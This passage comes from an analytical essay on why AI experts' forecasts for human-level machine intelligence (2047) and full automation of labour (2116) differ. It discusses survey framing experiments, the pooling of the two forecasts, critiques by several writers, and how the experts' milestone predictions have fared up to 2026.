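Besides asking the same people about both events, Heninger suggests checking whether people who saw harder narrow tasks gave later dates for HLMI. This can't work if the narrow tasks came after the HLMI question, as they did in 2022. Heninger doubts that a longer definition of "task" would help much, because most people wouldn't read it carefully.

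A fuller experiment would ask everyone both questions in random order and randomly vary the rest of the survey. Comparing people's first answers would show the gap between those who had seen only one question and those who had seen only the other. Their second answers would show whether the same person still gives different dates after seeing both definitions. Both answers are needed because some people would make their second match their first just to look consistent.

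| What to vary at random | What would happen if it causes the gap |
|---|---|
| Whether the questions about jobs, including the "last" job, come before the first question or after both | HLMI moves later when they come first, and FAOL moves earlier when they come after |
| Whether both questions include the disruption clause or neither does | The gap disappears, because both questions now make the same assumption |
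| Whether the HLMI definition adds that a whole occupation, including its physical work, counts as a task | HLMI moves later, towards FAOL |

Varying the order of the two questions as well makes sixteen versions of the survey. Each comparison would still use every participant, so a survey of 2,778 people, as in 2023, would have about 1,390 on each side. AI Impacts already assigns its questions at random, so the extra work would be modest.

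No one seems to have published such a test. The 2019 repeat survey by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but it left out the FAOL question. The 2024 survey probably won't help either, since AI Impacts says it has used almost identical questions every year.

AI Impacts may already have useful evidence. Its 2022 questionnaire has a box after both the HLMI and the FAOL questions for comments on how respondents interpreted them. If the FAOL comments often mention robots, employers or the law and the HLMI comments rarely do, the two groups were probably answering different questions.

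## What the surveys can still be used for

Even people who think the experts' dates depend on wording rarely conclude that the surveys are worthless. They disagree about what to keep.

### A rough range of years

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander considers replacing his essay with "WE DON'T KNOW", but tentatively decides against it. He concludes that AI able to do anything humans can do will probably arrive 10 to 40 years after he wrote the essay, between 2033 and 2063, with a wide margin for error on both sides.

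Besides the survey, he relies on two forecasts. Users of Metaculus, a website where thousands of people compete at forecasting, expected somewhat easier milestones in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Ajeya Cotra of the foundation Open Philanthropy had estimated when someone could afford enough computing power to train an AI comparable to a human brain, and had recently moved her date from 2052 to 2040.

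Alexander makes a modest defence of the range, arguing that anyone who thinks human-level AI is more likely to arrive in 20 years than in 20 seconds or 20 millennia is already making a forecast. A forecast only has to improve on that rough guess to be useful. He also worries that people use "we don't know" as an excuse to decide that AI must be far away because nobody can be sure it is coming soon, or the reverse.

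He admits that the FAOL answers are arguably an exception. The exception is large, since the 2022 survey put FAOL 142 years away. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, as he argues, that is no reason to drop one date rather than the other. He could reply that the HLMI date roughly agrees with the other two forecasts. This is some support for it, but Metaculus users and Cotra both revised their dates partly in response to the same GPT models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

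### One date for both questions

Adamczewski pools the FAOL and HLMI answers, giving the two questions equal weight. In the pooled 2023 forecast, the probability of automating "all tasks or occupations" reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103.

Part of the reason is how other writers use the survey. Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2024 preprint. Of the seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave HLMI alone and one gave both. The sample is small, but those six articles left out the survey's 2116 date for FAOL. Adamczewski thinks people will remember only one headline number anyway, and that publishing two lets them choose the one that suits them.

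In 2023, the median estimates of the chance within twenty years were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. Pooling them by taking their average gives 16%, which was not the typical answer in either group. Adamczewski instead uses the median of the pooled answers, which has the same drawback. For these two sets of answers, it would fall somewhere between 4% and 30%, too high for most of the FAOL group and too low for most of the HLMI group.

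So 16% is a poor description of what anyone thinks. It may still be a better forecast. Suppose the two questions are about the same event, and let x be 1 if it happens within twenty years and 0 if it doesn't. Score each forecast by its squared distance from x, so that lower is better. Then

½[(0.30 − x)² + (0.02 − x)²] − (0.16 − x)² = 0.14² ≈ 0.02,

whether x is 0 or 1. Someone who uses the average will therefore score better than someone who tosses a coin to choose between the two answers can expect to. (The median comes with no such guarantee.) But if HLMI and FAOL are different events, one could happen without the other, and 16% is a forecast of neither.

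Adamczewski replies to critics of pooling that science always combines things that are alike in some ways and different in others. The survey's published dates already average over the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, so anyone who objects to pooling on principle should object to those dates too. This is a fair point about consistency, but those two forms ask about the same event, and people dispute whether HLMI and FAOL are the same event. Since differences in meaning seem to explain less than half of the gap, the pooled date is defensible as a rough forecast, as long as the two original dates appear next to it. Adamczewski also wants the original dates to stay available, and is only moderately confident that pooling is an improvement.

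The width of the pooled forecast deserves less trust. Taking medians instead of averages makes the curve look more confident, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement. The respondents disagreed far more than the curve suggests. For 2048, the middle half of them gave estimates ranging from 1% to 60%.

### What researchers believe

Heninger thinks it is useful to know what AI researchers expect, even if they turn out to be wrong. But because of the gap, Heninger can't tell whether the median researcher thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in all areas, is achievable in the foreseeable future or perhaps never. Heninger treats a date of 2116 as "maybe never" because the fixed-years questions stop at fifty years and anything much later is extrapolation.

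"Maybe never" seems too strong. The fixed-probabilities questions have no such limit, and the median respondent who got them in 2023 gave FAOL a 50% chance within 70 years, by 2093. Heninger's reading fits the fixed-years group better, since that group's median chance of FAOL within 50 years was only 10%.

Grace defended the survey in the FAQ that AI Impacts published on 31 October 2025. She concedes that experts' predictions are "inconsistent and unreliable" and says people should treat them as rough estimates that justify further careful analysis more than action based on the exact numbers. She still thinks they are worth collecting. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI worries about it threatening humanity's existence, and the survey disproves this even if every number in it is inaccurate. She also argues that policymakers have to guess at a technology's benefits and harms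 when they decide whether to rush it or regulate it carefully, and she would rather hear from many well-informed people than rely on the unstated guesses of a few.

Her point about worried researchers is the stronger one, because that result holds up fairly well when the wording changes. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents four different questions about extinction or similarly bad outcomes, and each median answer was 5% or 10%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little thought to the social impact of such machines.

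The same approach gives a modest result about timelines. In 2023, half of the HLMI group who got fixed-years questions gave at least a 30% chance of HLMI within twenty years. In the FAOL group, about 15% gave FAOL at least that chance. So whichever question is better, a sizeable minority of AI researchers took seriously the idea that machines could outperform people at all paid work by the early 2040s.

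Changes over time are also easier to interpret than the dates, because AI Impacts repeats its questions almost word for word. The HLMI and FAOL dates both moved earlier in the 2023 survey, so researchers' expectations probably shifted that year. For 2016 to 2022, the answers to the two questions differ too much to tell whether expectations changed.

### Yarrow Bouchard and the Forecasting Research Institute

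In November 2025, Yarrow Bouchard also used the gap to criticize another survey, in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* and in the discussion that followed. The institute had given its panel three scenarios for AI in 2030. Even in the "slow progress" scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard argued that this could push respondents towards expecting fast progress, because no scenario described a near-standstill. To show how much wording can matter, Bouchard cited the 69-year difference between the dates in the AI researchers' survey after "essentially just" changing "tasks" to "occupations".

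One of the panel report's authors replied that respondents had to choose the scenario that best matched reality, so the slow one also covered anything slower. Some panellists thought AI was already at that level. The author accepted that framing always has some influence, but said people could reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations are the same.

That reply is right about the AI Impacts survey. The two questions differ in more than one word, and the gap doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. But Bouchard also made a point that the reply doesn't answer, which is that nobody can tell how much wording matters from a single version of a question. AI Impacts at least asked two versions and published both results. (The institute's author said that it was running framing tests on its own panel.)

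Bouchard's most dramatic example came from an earlier study by the institute, in which the estimated chance of human extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of 750,000 depending on how the question was asked. Respondents gave a median of 5% when asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when asked for "1 in X" after seeing examples such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

These respondents were not AI experts. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, describes them as college graduates, largely from the UK and the US. Both versions ask about the same event, so this is a clearer framing effect than the HLMI–FAOL gap, but it may be weak evidence of how AI researchers answer questions about dates. Grace says in the FAQ that, as far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. She also doubts that people who say 5% mean a tiny probability, since anyone who believed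 the chance was 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1%.

The same exchange exposed a different mistake. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but reported the answers as probabilities. Someone certain that 30% would choose the slow scenario would answer 30%, and so would someone who thought this only more likely than not. The forum user titotal analysed the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the institute corrected its report.

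### Coherent answers can still be wrong

If incoherence is the problem, researchers could ask people to fix incoherent answers and discard any that remain incoherent. A 2026 survey about AI's economic effects did this. The researchers asked economists, AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) to forecast economic growth overall, and also assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. The three scenarios were meant to cover every possibility, so a person's overall forecast had to lie between their lowest and highest scenario forecasts. The researchers invited the experts and superforecasters to reconsider answers that broke this rule or looked odd in other ways, and left out any that still broke it.

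In the growth results, the number of members of the public fell from 401 to 261, while the combined number in the other three groups fell only from 159 to 146. The medians barely changed. The economists' overall forecast stayed at 2.5% a year for both 2030 and 2050, and their forecast for 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5% to 3.3%.

So a group's median can remain usable even if a fair number of its members are incoherent. But AI Impacts couldn't use this method on the HLMI–FAOL gap, because nobody answered both questions. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a person who expects FAOL in 2290 and HLMI in 2300 is coherent but may be wrong by centuries.

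Incoherence does guarantee some inaccuracy. Suppose that HLMI implies FAOL, and let h and f be the best probabilities anyone could give for HLMI and FAOL within twenty years on the evidence of 2023. Then h can't be greater than f, and the errors in the two medians must satisfy

|0.30 − h| + |0.02 − f| ≥ 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28.

At least one of the medians was therefore off by 14 percentage points or more. The inequality can't show which one, but the accuracy of the respondents' other forecasts can help.

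### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Alexander graded the forecasts for the 32 narrow milestones in 2023, and the 2016 respondents came out well. He counts six milestones that arrived earlier than forecast and six that were late, with only one outside the range that respondents had been 90% sure of. That one was beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds, which AI had still not done. The respondents had even named 2023 as the year when AI would write a good high-school history essay, and by Alexander's grading they were exactly right. (His table seems to show eight late milestones, not six. Three arrived up to a year late and five were overdue.)

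The 2022 respondents forecast milestones badly. Nine milestones had happened by the time Alexander graded the forecasts, all earlier than respondents expected. Three had happened before the survey went out. For example, respondents expected a program to beat top poker professionals in 2027, but Pluribus had done so in 2019. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that respondents had put four to ten years away. The order in which respondents expected the milestones also correlated only weakly with the actual order, at 0.1 to 0.2.

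Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did. If those 10% estimates had been accurate, only about three of the 32 milestones should ever have come that early. The grading is partly subjective, and two milestones count as achieved in Alexander's 2016 table but not in his 2022 one. Still, regrading a few disputed milestones wouldn't make the 2022 forecasts accurate.

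Alexander suspects that respondents gave similar lengths of time in both years, which happened to be accurate in 2016. If so, their early success is weak evidence that they can forecast HLMI.

### The record in late 2026

In 2023, respondents expected the longest wait, 27 years, for AI to solve one of a list of long-standing open problems in mathematics without further human input.

AI has since solved several long-standing open problems. If it solved any of them without human help, as the question required, it did so about 24 years before 2050, the year by which the surveyed researchers gave it a 50% chance.

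That wouldn't mean that HLMI will also come 24 years early, because any milestone forecast for 2050 that has already been reached must have come early. The result is better evidence about the order of events. Respondents expected HLMI three years before AI solved a famous open problem, but AI solved the open problems first. They seem to have misjudged which abilities would be hardest for machines, and the last obstacles to HLMI may be tasks that weren't on the list.

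More recent forecasts of human-level AI cover different events. The next table compares the 2023 dates with those the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel in April and May 2026.

| Forecast | What has to happen | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| FAOL, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
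| Adamczewski's pooled forecast, 2023 | Either of the above | 2073 |
| Panel's experts, 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90% of professionals at most non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel's superforecasters, 2026 | As for the panel's experts | 2047, if before 2100 |

The panel's dates look close to the HLMI date, but they assume that the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. To get an overall probability of 50%, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast was 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between those points gives about 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate answers.)

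The panel's event also has a less demanding definition than HLMI, so someone who expects it around 2057 should normally expect HLMI no earlier than that. The panel's answers therefore don't confirm the HLMI date of 2047, and they are compatible with a considerably later date for FAOL.

The panel may also be too cautious. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take human experts 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open and more than seven months of the year left, the evaluation group METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

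None of this settles whether 2047 or 2116 is the better date, and waiting may not settle it soon. Suppose HLMI and FAOL are the same event and someone starts out trusting the two 2023 forecasts equally. The chance of the event by 2047 is 50% under the HLMI forecast and between 10% and 20% under the FAOL forecast. If it has happened by then, that person should favour the HLMI forecast by between 2.5 to 1 and 5 to 1. If it hasn't, they should favour the FAOL forecast by at most 1.8 to 1.
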